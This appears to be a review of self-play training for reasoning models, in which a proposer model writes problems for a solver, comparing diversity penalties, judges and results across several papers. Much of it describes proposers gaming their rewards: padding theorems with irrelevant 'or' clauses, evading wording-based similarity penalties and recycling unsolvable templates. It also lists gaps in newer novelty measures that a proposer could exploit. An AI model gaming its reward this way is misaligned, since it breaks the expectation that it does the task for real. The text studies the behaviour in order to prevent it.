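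The comparison has no model trained on the 11,600 human examples alone, so it does not show how much the generated questions added to them. Nor do the ablations separate the two uses of human data. They do show that examples in the prompt are not enough by themselves. Without training for the proposer, the larger model's mathematics average fell from 71.0 to 68.0, close to R-Zero's 67.6. (The paper's text describes a smaller drop of 1.9 points, but its table gives 3.0.)

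The human examples seemed to limit drift. The measured variety of word pairs in R-Zero's questions fell by more than 40% in the first 50 steps, and the questions later became much longer, while the variety and length of R-Few's questions stayed fairly stable. When Yu, Liang and colleagues took human data from a single subject, the solver's largest gains tended to be in that subject.

Even a very small set of human-written problems can help when a stronger model writes variants of them. With 100 human-written problems, Yeo and colleagues' method of editing SymPy code improved the solver by 8%, compared with 4% from training on the 100 problems alone.

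Huang and colleagues' experiments supply the human-only comparison that R-Few lacks. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a labelled set of mathematics problems, on R-Zero's generated questions, or on both mixed together. These are averages of their published scores:

| Training data | Seven mathematics tests | Three general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 50.6 | 32.1 |
| Generated | 49.9 | 31.1 |
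| Mixed | 51.0 | 33.1 |

Training on generated questions came within about a point of training on human ones, and training on a mixture of the two did slightly better than either. The mixture's lead over human data in mathematics comes entirely from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Without that test, human data alone is ahead by 0.2 points.

OPT-Zero gained a similar amount from outside data. When Jiang and colleagues drew 30% of the solver's problems from an existing set, the average over six test sets rose from 81.6% to 82.9%. A teacher model helped expand that set from problems curated by experts, so it is not purely human-written.

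Huang and colleagues got their best result by training first with R-Zero and then on the human problems, which scored 2.35 points higher than training on the human problems alone. They suggest that mixing the two sources dilutes the human data, while training on generated questions first gives the model reasoning skills that help it use the human data better. Another possible explanation is that the final stage, with only human problems and correct answers, undoes some of the errors from R-Zero's pseudo-labels. The model trained in sequence also received more training, and there was no run in the reverse order, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the order.

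## Loss of variety in the generated problems

Without human examples to follow, a trained proposer tends to write many versions of a few problems. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, reproduces several questions from an R-Zero run. They all ask for the smallest positive whole number $n$ that makes one polynomial divisible by another. These are four of them, with the answers added:

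| Polynomial | Must be divisible by | Smallest $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x^n + x^{n-1} + \cdots + x + 1$ | $x^3 + x^2 + x + 1$ | 3 |
| $x^n + x^{n-1} + \cdots + x + 1$ | $x^4 + 1$ | 7 |
| $x^n + x^{n-1} + \cdots + x + 1$ | $x^2 + x + 1$ | 2 |
| $x^n + 1$ | $x^2 + x + 1$ | none |

The first three all depend on rewriting the long sum as $(x^{n+1} - 1)/(x - 1)$. The last has no answer, because dividing $x^n + 1$ by $x^2 + x + 1$ always leaves a remainder of $2$, $x + 1$ or $-x$.

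Mishra sorted the output of several proposers into 128 groups by the similarity of their text. R-Zero's largest group held 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average, and almost all of them were polynomial questions like these. R-Zero's questions covered 65 of the 128 groups, down from 89 for the untrained model.

### Why a few templates take over

A difficulty reward scores each problem separately. In R-Zero, a polynomial question that splits the solver's answers evenly earns the proposer the maximum difficulty reward, and each of the next hundred versions of that question can earn it too. Templates that score well appear more often in the next batch, where training reinforces them again. Templates that the proposer rarely writes have few chances to earn a reward.

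This should correct itself, because the reward for a template falls once the solver has mastered it. But R-Zero freezes the solver while it trains the proposer, so the reward for a template doesn't fall during that phase. The proposer can also make a familiar template difficult again by changing a few terms, and the solver may keep giving different answers to a question with no right answer, however much it improves. When the reward for a template does fall, the proposer can switch to another and return to the first one later.

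Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, contrast this with board games. The rules of a game ensure that a position is hard only if it demands good play, but nothing ensures that a question is hard for a good reason just because the solver's answers to it disagree. In their R-Zero runs, nearly all the narrowing happened between the first and second of five rounds.

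### A penalty on repeated wording

R-Zero's penalty for similar questions uses BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. The system computes the distance $1 - \text{BLEU}$ between every pair of questions in a batch and clusters the questions, with a distance threshold of 0.5. Each question then loses reward in proportion to the size of its cluster:

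$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \frac{|C|}{B}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of the solver's answers that agree, $|C|$ is the number of questions in the cluster and $B$ is the number in the batch. A question whose cluster makes up 30% of the batch loses 0.3.

When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty, their 4-billion-parameter model's average score after training fell from 49.07 to 45.76 in mathematics and from 31.15 to 28.73 in general reasoning. The loss in mathematics was about half of R-Zero's gain over the untrained model.

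It does not prevent repetition, though, partly because it compares questions only within one batch, so a proposer can reuse last round's template without penalty. It can also miss questions that set the same task in different words, and wording is easy to change. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, had GPT-5.6-Sol sort 200 questions from R-Zero's fifth round by mathematical task. The three most common types made up 59.5% of the sample, but R-Zero's own clustering split the largest type into 22 clusters.

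Such a split shrinks the penalty. Suppose one type of question fills 30% of a batch. Each of these questions would lose 0.30 in reward if they were all in one cluster, but only about 0.014 if they were spread evenly over 22 clusters. With the smaller penalty, a question that divides the solver's answers evenly would keep nearly 99% of its reward.

### Comparing solutions instead of wording

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tracked repetition in R-Zero's questions over five rounds. The BLEU penalty kept falling, which suggested that the questions were becoming more varied. But in the reasoning they required, the questions became more similar to each other and to those of earlier rounds. The share of new questions that GPT-4o judged to be duplicates of earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%. The researchers call this mismatch the *diversity illusion*.

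Their system, R-Diverse, compares how problems are solved. Take these two:

- A farm has chickens and rabbits, with 35 heads and 94 legs. How many rabbits are there?
- A car park holds motorcycles and cars, 20 vehicles on 54 wheels. How many are cars?

The two texts have few word sequences in common, so BLEU treats them as different. R-Diverse has a 7-billion-parameter coding model translate each problem into a Python function that would solve it. The prompt tells the model to move all the numbers into the function's default arguments and forbids meaningful names such as "rabbits". For the first problem, the result is essentially this:

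```python
def solver(n1=35, n2=94):
    x, y = symbols("x y")
    return solve([x + y - n1, 2*x + 4*y - n2], [x, y])[y]
```

The function for the second problem differs only in its default values, which are 20 and 54. Both functions compute $(n_2 - 2n_1)/2$, which gives 12 rabbits and 7 cars. A second model converts each function into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that similar code gets similar embeddings. The system measures the similarity of two functions as the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Comparing embeddings rather than the code's text makes the measure less sensitive to leftover differences such as the constants.

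R-Diverse uses this similarity in two penalties. One replaces BLEU in the within-batch clustering. The other compares each new problem $q$ with a memory of problems from all earlier rounds that passed the difficulty filter:

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,s_{\max}(q) - 0.5\,]_+ + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,s_{\text{mean}}(q) - 0.25\,]_+$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the similarity to the closest stored problem, $s_{\text{mean}}$ is the average similarity to all of them, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The maximum catches a copy of one particular problem. The mean catches a problem that copies nothing exactly but belongs to a kind that already fills the memory.

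If a new problem has a maximum similarity of 0.9 and a mean similarity of 0.35, the penalty is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The difficulty reward in R-Diverse is at most 0.5, so the penalty removes at least half of that reward. R-Diverse also replays old problems as 30% of the solver's training data to reduce forgetting.

The table gives average mathematics scores.

| Model | System | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
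|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | R-Zero | 49.07 | 42.9 |
| 4 billion parameters | R-Diverse | 50.68 | 52.59 |
| 8 billion parameters | R-Zero | 54.69 | 53.1 |
| 8 billion parameters | R-Diverse | 55.40 | 56.46 |

On the smaller model, R-Diverse's best score is 3.5 points higher than R-Zero's best, but after three rounds each, the lead is only 1.6 points. Most of the 3.5-point gap comes from later rounds, when R-Diverse keeps improving while R-Zero declines.

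The averages make the improvement look steadier than it was. The smaller model's score on the short AIME 2025 test rose from 2.2 in the second round to 6.3 in the third and 16.0 in the fourth. Its average over the five benchmarks other than the two AIME tests still rose overall but dipped in the fourth round, with scores of 64.3, 65.9, 66.4, 65.6 and 67.6 in successive rounds.

Li, He and colleagues also removed parts of the system. Dropping both terms of the memory penalty lowered the final score from 52.59 to 49.88, and dropping either one alone lowered it to about 50.6. Removing replay lowered it to 51.18, and measuring similarity by wording again lowered it to 50.50. The long memory therefore mattered somewhat more than the better measure of similarity.

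### Other definitions of a new problem

*OCNR* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) rewards the proposer for problems that differ from those the solver has already trained on, as measured by the solver's internal activations when it processes a problem. A small detector learns a central point for the activations of past training problems, and the proposer earns a bonus for problems whose activations are far from that point. When Li, Huang and colleagues rebuilt OCNR from its published description, its best mathematics average was 49.57, compared with 49.10 for R-Zero in the same setting. OCNR generated 20,000 candidates per round, twice as many as R-Zero.

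Prism, the system that Mishra built, rewards coverage of mathematics as a whole. Before training, it divides about 12,500 human-written competition problems into 128 groups by the embeddings of their text. It then assigns each generated problem to the nearest group and multiplies its difficulty reward by

$$1 + 5\,e^{-n_c/\bar{n}}$$

where $n_c$ is a running count of problems in that group and $\bar{n}$ is the average count over all groups. The factor is 6 for an empty group, 2.8 for one with an average count and 1.03 for one with five times the average. The counts carry over from round to round. Prism's problems covered 107 of the 128 groups, and its ten largest groups held 42.4% of them, compared with 79.5% for R-Zero.

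Prism scored 81.0 against R-Zero's 79.6 on MATH-500, and 61.3 against 57.3 on AMC, a high-school competition. Mishra describes the R-Zero baseline as a new run under identical conditions, but all seven of its benchmark scores match, to the second decimal place, those Huang and colleagues published. A new run would be very unlikely to reproduce them that closely.

Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenSIR*, start the pool with a single problem, "What is 1+1?", and reward each new problem for its distance from the nearest one already in the pool. The proposer must also list up to three mathematical concepts that each problem involves. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training with the distance reward produced problems with 5,914 distinct concepts, compared with 3,328 without it. The solver's average mathematics score rose from 25.58 before training to 29.57 with the reward and 26.84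 without it, so most of the gain depended on the reward.

For each batch, the vocabulary dropout method of Dineen and colleagues blocks a random 15% or 25% of the tokens that the proposer could otherwise write, except those that the required format needs. The method does not define novelty. If the proposer has settled on the phrase "smallest positive integer", "smallest" may be blocked in one batch and "integer" in the next. The proposer can work around any one set of blocked tokens, but it cannot rely on a fixed substitute because the set keeps changing.

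The best share of tokens to block depended on the size of the model. An 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 43.8 over six mathematics tests with 25% of tokens blocked, compared with 39.4 without blocking. A 4-billion-parameter solver averaged 38.3 without blocking, 39.3 with 15% blocked and 36.5 with 25% blocked. When an 8-billion-parameter proposer wrote problems for a 4-billion-parameter solver, blocking lowered the average by 1.4 points.

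### How far to trust the measures

The proposer's reward cannot show whether variety is falling. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports a nine-round run on Absolute Zero's three task types and compares rewards with *epiplexity*, an estimate in bits of how much structure a model with limited computation could learn from the problems. Between the first and second rounds, the solver's reward on input-finding tasks rose from 0.15 to 0.57, while the epiplexity of those tasks rose only from 48,800 to 49,400 bits.

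Measures of variety can also disagree. In R-Zero runs without dropout, Dineen and colleagues found that overlap in wording and the share of questions far from any earlier one both stayed flat, while epiplexity and the Vendi score showed an early collapse. The Vendi score is an effective number of distinct items. For example, 100 identical questions score 1, and 100 entirely unrelated ones score 100. The Vendi score and the share of distant questions were computed from the same embeddings, so they disagreed only because they summarized those embeddings differently.

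Once a measure becomes part of the reward, the proposer may learn to raise the score without adding variety, as it did with BLEU. Each newer measure has gaps that could allow this:

- *Solver code.* A pointless extra step in a question adds lines to its code and can make it look new. The opposite error is also possible. Many number-theory questions translate into a loop that tries $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ until a condition holds, even when a person would need quite different ideas to solve them.
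- *A single central point.* If past training problems fall into two distant families, the point that best represents both may lie between them. A truly new kind of problem near that point would earn little, and more problems from either family could still earn a bonus.
- *Fixed groups.* A proposer could mention circles in an algebra question to move it into a less crowded group. Prism's groups also cannot represent any topic that is missing from the original competition problems.
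- *Distance from the pool.* Odd wording or an unusual setting may increase the distance between text embeddings without changing the mathematics.

None of the papers shows a proposer exploiting these gaps. The best protection is to measure variety in a way that the reward does not use. Mishra acknowledges that Prism is rewarded and evaluated with the same embeddings, so the 107 groups are mainly evidence that the proposer responded to its reward.

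R-Diverse's evaluation is somewhat more independent. The share of its problems that GPT-4o classed as duplicates fell from 59% to 53%. But GPT-4o compared each problem only with its three nearest neighbours in the memory, chosen by embedding similarity, so a repeat that the embeddings missed would probably never have reached it. Its instructions were also very strict. They counted two problems as duplicates if both used the quadratic formula, for example, and told it to favour "duplicate" when in doubt. The trends are therefore more informative than the percentages.

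Human annotators labelled the topics of 50 OpenSIR problems from each of three stages of training. The problems were mostly algebra, arithmetic and geometry at first, and later also included calculus, optimisation, trigonometry and statistics. Fifty problems from R-Zero covered only a few topics. The samples are small, but the proposer had no way to learn how the annotators would judge its problems.

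Vocabulary dropout is harder to exploit in this way because it doesn't reward any measure of variety. It could still produce only paraphrases, since a proposer that can't use the word "smallest" can write "least". Dineen and colleagues therefore checked several measures and found more variety on all of them. The Vendi score was about 15 higher with dropout at both model sizes.

Part of that difference came from ill-posed questions and wrong answers. GPT-4.1-mini independently solved the final round's questions to check them. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the difference in Vendi score shrank to 7.5 among well-posed questions and to 2.8 among those whose stated answer was also correct. Smaller samples tend to lower the score, so the true loss of variety is probably smaller, but counting all the generated questions overstates how much useful variety dropout adds.

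### Whether variety caused the gains

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that switch one source of variety on or off. The systems use different tests and models, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Change | Without | With | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero: wording penalty | 45.8 | 49.1 | +3.3 |
| R-Diverse: memory penalty | 49.9 | 52.6 | +2.7 |
| OpenSIR: distance reward | 26.8 | 29.6 | +2.7 |
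| Dropout of 25%, 8 billion parameters | 39.4 | 43.8 | +4.4 |
| Dropout of 25%, 4 billion parameters | 38.3 | 36.5 | −1.8 |
| Prism: coverage reward, MATH-500 only | 79.6 | 80.5 | +0.9 |

Most of the changes helped, so variety probably matters, but some of the differences are weak evidence. Prism's 0.9-point difference amounts to about four of the 500 test problems, which could easily be due to chance. Prism also aims for problems on which 75% of the solver's answers agree, while R-Zero aims for 50%, and Mishra did not test that change separately. More than four-fifths of the large gain from dropout came from AMC and the two AIME tests, which have few problems and gave unstable results. The baseline's standard error on AMC was 7.7 points.

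Dropout also gave the solver more usable data. Without it, only 6.4% of the larger proposer's questions had a suitable level of agreement, and most of the rest were too easy. Dropout raised the share to 17.6%, which gave the solver 1,408 questions in the final round instead of 510. A solver might improve with nearly three times as many questions even if they were no more varied.

Dineen and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the questions. They took the final questions from several 8-billion-parameter runs, kept those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model averaged 41.3 with questions from the dropout run and 38.2 with those from the baseline. Wrong answers and the live interaction between proposer and solver therefore can't fully explain the difference, but the number of questions might, because the share that survived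 the check ranged from 20% to 31% across the runs.

Li, Huang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in an independent comparison. They ran several systems for five rounds on the same 4-billion-parameter model and recorded each system's best mathematics average. R-Diverse reached 49.82, only 0.7 points above R-Zero. Some of the disagreement may come from the code or the scoring, because they rebuilt R-Diverse from its description and measured 46.17 for the untrained model, where Li, He and colleagues had measured 42.58. They were also comparing R-Diverse with their own system. Even so, R-Diverse's original lead of 3.5 points now looks like the upper end of what to expect.

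The R-Quest system can be used to compare repeated problems with invalid ones. It first trains the solver to reject invalid questions, using labels from GPT-5.6-Sol. To check for novelty, a frozen copy of the original model compares each question with eight others chosen at random from the same batch, and the question earns no difficulty reward if any of the eight is the same kind of task. If a share $q$ of the batch is the same kind of task as the question, it passes with a probability of about $(1 - q)^8$, which is 43% when $q$ is 10% and 6% when $q$ is 30%.

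The five most common types of question grew from 17% to 69% of R-Zero's training data over five rounds. In R-Quest's data, the five most common types made up 24% in the fifth round. R-Quest's best mathematics average was 51.64, compared with 51.02 without the novelty check and 50.27 without the validity check. In runs of ten rounds, the version without the validity check eventually collapsed, while the version without the novelty check declined only mildly and kept scoring higher than the untrained model.

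Invalid questions seem to have done more harm than repeated ones, at least in this system, but the two problems may be connected. A template like the unsolvable polynomial question can keep earning reward because it has no right answer for the solver to learn, so the templates that last longest may often be faulty. If so, a penalty on repetition would help partly by breaking up runs of invalid questions. No experiment has tested this directly.

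More variety is not always better. When Li, Huang and colleagues compared each question with 16 others instead of eight, the share of the five most common question types in the fourth round fell from 30.0% to 16.8%, but the solver scored lower in mathematics throughout. They suggest that the stricter check also removed harder versions of familiar exercises, which the solver could still have learned from.

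## Contrived problems in long training runs

A theorem can be true, new and hard for the solver to prove, and still be useless for training. Take this statement about a positive number $x$:

$$x^2 + 1 \ge 2x \quad \text{or} \quad x^3 = 12x + 7 \quad \text{or} \quad x^5 < x^2 - 40$$

A statement of the form "A or B" is true if either part is, so this one holds because $(x-1)^2 \ge 0$. The other two parts only make it harder to see which part to prove. A proposer that gets more reward when the solver often fails can therefore gain by adding such parts, and a proof checker will still accept any valid proof of the longer statement.

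Bailey and colleagues argue that self-generated training stops helping in long runs because of this kind of degeneration. They observed it in a run of several million proof attempts and built a system called Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS) to prevent it.

### Problems written for a target

The goal of SGS is to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems in Lean as possible. The theorems are machine translations of mathematics problems, mostly from a large human-written collection. Bailey and colleagues first removed theorems that existing provers could prove easily. They also removed statements whose negation a prover could prove, and others that GPT-5 mini judged impossible.

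The solver, the proposer and a judge called the *Guide* all start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for Lean. The Guide's weights stay fixed during the run. Each round has four steps:

1. For every target that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer sees the target and writes a simpler theorem that should help to prove it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
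3. The Guide compares each new theorem with its target and gives it a score.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems with a pass rate of 0.5 or less, and the proposer trains on its reward.

The proposer's reward is a product of two factors:

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

The difficulty factor $R_{\text{solve}}$ is one minus the pass rate. It is zero if the solver never succeeds, or if the pass rate is among the highest 30% in the batch. The Guide's factor combines three ratings:

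$$R_{\text{guide}} = \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})$$

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5. Complexity runs from 0 to 4 and concerns the theorem's conclusion, the part to be proved. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole factor is zero. These made-up examples show how the parts combine:

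| New theorem | Pass rate | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful lemma | 2/8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 × 7 = 5.25 |
| Same lemma, needless assumption | 2/8 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 |
| Tidy but unrelated theorem | 2/8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 × 4 = 3 |
| Several unrelated "or" clauses | 1/8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.875 × 0 = 0 |

The formula penalizes complexity much more heavily than irrelevance. A simple theorem unrelated to the target still receives more than half the reward of a useful lemma, while a relevant theorem with a complicated conclusion receives none.

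The product also discourages copying. A copy of an unproved target usually has a pass rate of zero, so it gets no reward, unlike a copy of one of *CompassPlay*'s seed theorems, which the solver had already proved.

### Training without the Guide

When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide's score from the reward, more than 80% of the proposer's theorems eventually had "or" in their conclusions, compared with under 10% of the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the targets' average length. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to those of the target set.

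The two proposers each wrote a theorem for the same target, a statement about the sides of a triangle. By round 195, the proposer trained with the Guide wrote one that assumes an order for the side lengths, which is a natural way to split the target's proof into cases. The proposer trained without the Guide wrote a convoluted string of alternatives.

The solver had far more solvable problems to train on in the version without the Guide, especially after about 4 million generations (complete outputs from the model), but it proved fewer targets. This run would have looked better than the one with the Guide if judged by the number of valid problems of suitable difficulty.

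To estimate where each run would end, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets proved so far:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the number of generations, $R_0$ is the share proved at the start and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. At $C_{\text{mid}}$ generations, the solver has covered half the distance from $R_0$ to the ceiling, and $B$ controls how quickly it approaches the ceiling. The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it.

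This 1.6-point gap is weak evidence. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data gave ceilings with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences smaller than that. If each ceiling has an independent error of 1.1 points, their difference has an error of about 1.6 points, as large as the gap. These errors don't include any variation between repeated runs.

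The recorded results are somewhat more convincing, because the version with the Guide had proved more targets at every point in training. But the surge in solvable, convoluted theorems came only at around 4 million generations, so it can't explain the lead before then. The Guide may also have helped by favouring relevant theorems from the start.

### Seeing the targets

Two further versions of SGS changed what the proposer saw and whether it learned:

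| Version | Sees targets | Proposer learns | Guide | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | Yes | No | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Worse than both, better than ordinary training |
| No targets | No | Yes | No | No better than ordinary training |

Ordinary training here means reinforcement learning on the 3,323 targets alone. The proposer that saw no targets was asked for an interesting theorem from any area of mathematics. It learned to write many theorems of suitable difficulty, but training on them did not help the solver prove more targets. The only important difference between this version and the one without a Guide is that this proposer did not see the targets, so showing them seems to have helped more than the Guide did.

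Freezing the proposer is a simple way to stop it from exploiting its reward. But as the solver mastered the frozen proposer's problems, fewer useful ones remained, until the solver was training on little except the targets. Poor formatting may have added to the shortage. Before training, only 51.5% of the proposer's outputs contained a theorem that the system could extract. Training raises that share, but freezing the proposer prevents this increase.

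AlphaProof's proposer is also frozen, but it is much more capable and writes far more variants of each theorem, so the solver may take longer to exhaust them.

If the new theorems work as stepping stones, the solver should train on more of them as it gets close to proving a target. Bailey and colleagues found this pattern in the last 300 targets that SGS proved. The pattern doesn't show that the stepping stones caused the proofs, because a solver improving for any other reason would also prove more theorems related to a target shortly before proving the target itself.

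After 6.3 million generations, or about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover does with four attempts at each. By then the solver had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and had trained on its successes, and any theorem it had proved even once counted, so the comparison doesn't show that it had become the better prover.

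The comparison with ordinary training is fairer. The fitted ceiling for SGS was 7% higher, and SGS passed the ceiling for ordinary training in fewer than 80 rounds. Bailey and colleagues also report that SGS proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary training never proved. That figure is harder to interpret, since ordinary training scores zero on this set by definition, and a second run of it might have proved some of these targets too. The SGS run also used 8 million generations, against 4 million for ordinary training.

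### Stepping stones for programming problems

Showing the proposer hard targets has also helped in programming. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) adapted Absolute Zero's program-writing tasks to do this. It started with 601 programming-contest problems and kept 146 as *goalposts*. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had failed all of these in 100 attempts, both before training and at every checkpoint of several reinforcement learning runs.

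The proposer works towards a goalpost in two steps. It first sees the goalpost and writes an easier problem, called the *lemma*. It then sees only the lemma and writes a harder problem, called the *lift*. Hiding the goalpost in the second step is meant to make the difficulty rise gradually from what the solver can already do, and to stop the proposer from copying superficial details. If $p$ is the solver's pass rate, the rewards are

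$$r_{\text{lemma}} = [4p(1-p)]^5 \qquad r_{\text{lift}} = 10p\left(\frac{1-p}{0.9}\right)^9$$

The first formula, for lemmas, applies when the pass rate $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second, for lifts, applies when $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.5. Outside these ranges the proposer loses 0.5. At a pass rate of 0.5, the proposer earns 1 for a lemma but only 0.03 for a lift. It earns the most for a lift at a pass rate of 0.1.

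Jana and colleagues tested the solver on 216 later contest problems. The table gives the percentage it solved on a single attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 20 attempts.

| Training | One attempt | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 29.7 |
| Absolute Zero | 17.5 | 31.2 |
| GASP | 18.3 | 33.7 |
| Contest problems | 18.9 | 33.1 |
| GASP and contest problems | 19.9 | 34.5 |

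With 20 attempts per problem, GASP leads Absolute Zero by 2.5 points, or five or six problems. The lead may be slightly inflated, because Jana and colleagues picked the best saved version of each GASP run by its score on these same test problems. The Absolute Zero result comes from a single published model, which its developers picked by its average score on several benchmarks.

Three GASP runs solved six, three and three goalposts. Of these, 11 were different problems, so only one was solved in more than one run. The solver also often failed at a later stage on a goalpost it had solved earlier. Luck therefore probably determined which goalposts it solved, but some progress seems real, since the earlier reinforcement learning runs had solved none. When the proposer skipped the lemma and wrote a hard problem directly, three runs solved only two goalposts between them.

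GASP has no judge, and some of its problems are contrived. In one goalpost, magnets on a grid stop a man in iron armour from moving, and the task is to find the largest number of cells he can reach from any starting point. The lemma simplifies this well, to finding the largest connected group of open cells in a maze. The lift allows diagonal connections and includes "additional complex patterns of walls", which change the input but not the method needed. Jana and colleagues observed that models often make a problem harder just by adding constraints. They suggest rewarding the proposer with a judge's score, because models can often recognise a good stepping stone more reliably than write one.

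### Rules in place of a judge

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, had earlier tried to keep generated theorems simple and varied with rules a program can apply. One model is both proposer and solver. The proposer takes a theorem the solver has already proved, its proof, and a lemma used in that proof, and writes a related theorem. The solver then tries 32 times to prove it.

The proposer trains by imitating a selection of its own theorems. A theorem qualifies if the solver proved it in at most a quarter of its attempts, but at least once, and if a correct proof used the given lemma. The system then calculates an "elegancy" score,

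$$E = \frac{\text{length of the shortest correct proof}}{\text{length of the theorem}}$$

and discards the lowest 20%. A long statement with a short proof, such as the "or" statement about $x$, gets a low score. The rule would be less effective against a theorem that joins many unrelated claims with "and", because each added claim lengthens the proof as well as the statement.

The last step adjusts the mix of topics. In early experiments, most of the generated theorems were about algebraic manipulation, even when the proposer had started from number theory. Dong and Ma therefore match each unproved statement in the original data set to the generated theorem with the most similar embedding. Theorems with more matches get more weight in training, up to about three times the average.

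Suppose only 10 of 100 generated theorems concern number theory, but half of the unproved statements do. If matching always stayed within a topic, those 10 theorems would get half the total weight without the limit and about 30% with it.

STP ran for 48 rounds in Lean, generating 3.6 million theorems and 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 machine-translated statements. The best earlier result, from a different model, was about 13%. Many of the remaining statements are impossible to prove. Dong and Ma checked 20 of them by hand and found only seven provable.

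A companion run in Isabelle, another formal language, shows why generated theorems can help. At one stage, only 131 of 2.5 million attempted proofs of the unproved statements were correct, so the solver had almost nothing to learn from. But the solver could prove at least 47% of the generated theorems.

The rules still allow odd theorems. From a theorem stating that $n - 1$ divides $n^k - 1$, the proposer produced one stating that the remainder when $x^n - 1$ is divided by $x - 1$ is at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so the bound is looser than necessary. Dong and Ma concede that an ordinary data set would be unlikely to include this theorem, but suggest that it may help the model connect algebra with number theory. Training on proofs of generated theorems helped on other problems. With 128 attempts per problem, the final model proved 61.2% of miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems,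 compared with 58.3% without those proofs in the final training.

When Bailey and colleagues ran STP on their 3,323 targets, it was ahead of SGS until about 1 million generations and behind it afterwards. This fits their view that problem quality matters most in long runs. But the two systems also train their solvers differently, and STP's proposer starts from proved theorems while SGS's starts from unproved ones, so SGS's later lead may not be due to its Guide.

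### Many theorems, few ideas

The number of theorems a solver can prove is a poor measure of progress, because it can grow indefinitely through variations on one idea. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) mathematically examines both the number and the variety of provable theorems.

The theory treats theorems as points in a graph. Two theorems are linked only if every solver of the kind being trained has a similar success rate on both. The proposer takes a theorem that the solver can prove and moves at random to a linked one. The solver is likely to prove the new theorem at least occasionally, so it can find proofs to train on. The theory also assumes that after each round of training, the solver can reliably prove all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of the theorems it trained on.

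How fast the solver's knowledge grows then depends on how the graph is connected. For a proposer that chooses evenly among linked theorems, the condition is that every finite set $A$ of theorems satisfies

$$\deg(A) \le \kappa \, |\partial A|$$

where $\deg(A)$ counts the link ends at theorems in $A$, $|\partial A|$ is the number of links leading out of the set, and $\kappa$ is a fixed constant. In other words, however much the solver knows, a fixed share of the links must lead to something new. If this holds and $\varepsilon < 1/(2\kappa^2)$, the number of provable theorems after $t$ rounds is at least a constant times

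$$\left(\frac{1 - \varepsilon}{1 - 1/(2\kappa^2)}\right)^{2t}$$

An endless branching tree where every theorem has three links meets the condition. A connected set of $n$ theorems in this tree has $3n$ link ends, and $n + 2$ of them lead out of the set. That is more than a third, so $\kappa = 3$ works, and with $\varepsilon = 1\%$ the formula guarantees growth of about 10% per round. An endless line fails the condition because a stretch of $n$ theorems has only two links leading out, however long it gets. The solver's knowledge can then grow by only one theorem at each end per round.

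The number of theorems a solver can prove may grow exponentially even if the new ones are just more and more complicated arithmetic. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within $\tau$ steps of something the solver can prove. If two solvers can each prove six theorems, but the first solver's are all in one cluster and the second's are spread over two, the second solver has more new theorems within $\tau$ steps.

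To measure the variety of a set of training theorems, they draw one at random, take $\tau$ random steps from it and look at where the walk ends:

$$\text{Div}_\tau = \frac{1}{\sum_x q(x)^2 / \pi(x)}$$

Here $q(x)$ is the probability that a short walk ends at theorem $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is the share of time that a very long random walk spends there. If the graph has 1,000 theorems that a long walk visits equally often, the measure is 0.2 when the short walks' endpoints are spread evenly over 200 of them, and 1 when they are spread evenly over all 1,000.

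Chen and Li also describe a proposer that chooses among linked theorems to raise this measure. Suppose there are four clusters of 100 theorems each, and every theorem links to the other 99 in its cluster and to one in each of the other three clusters. A proposer that picks a link at random leaves the cluster about 3% of the time (3/102), while Chen and Li's leaves about 75% of the time.

This result is about an idealised graph, and no one has yet built such a proposer for a language model. The theory assumes that the proposer can list every theorem linked to a given one, but can't adapt to the current solver or combine two theorems into a third.

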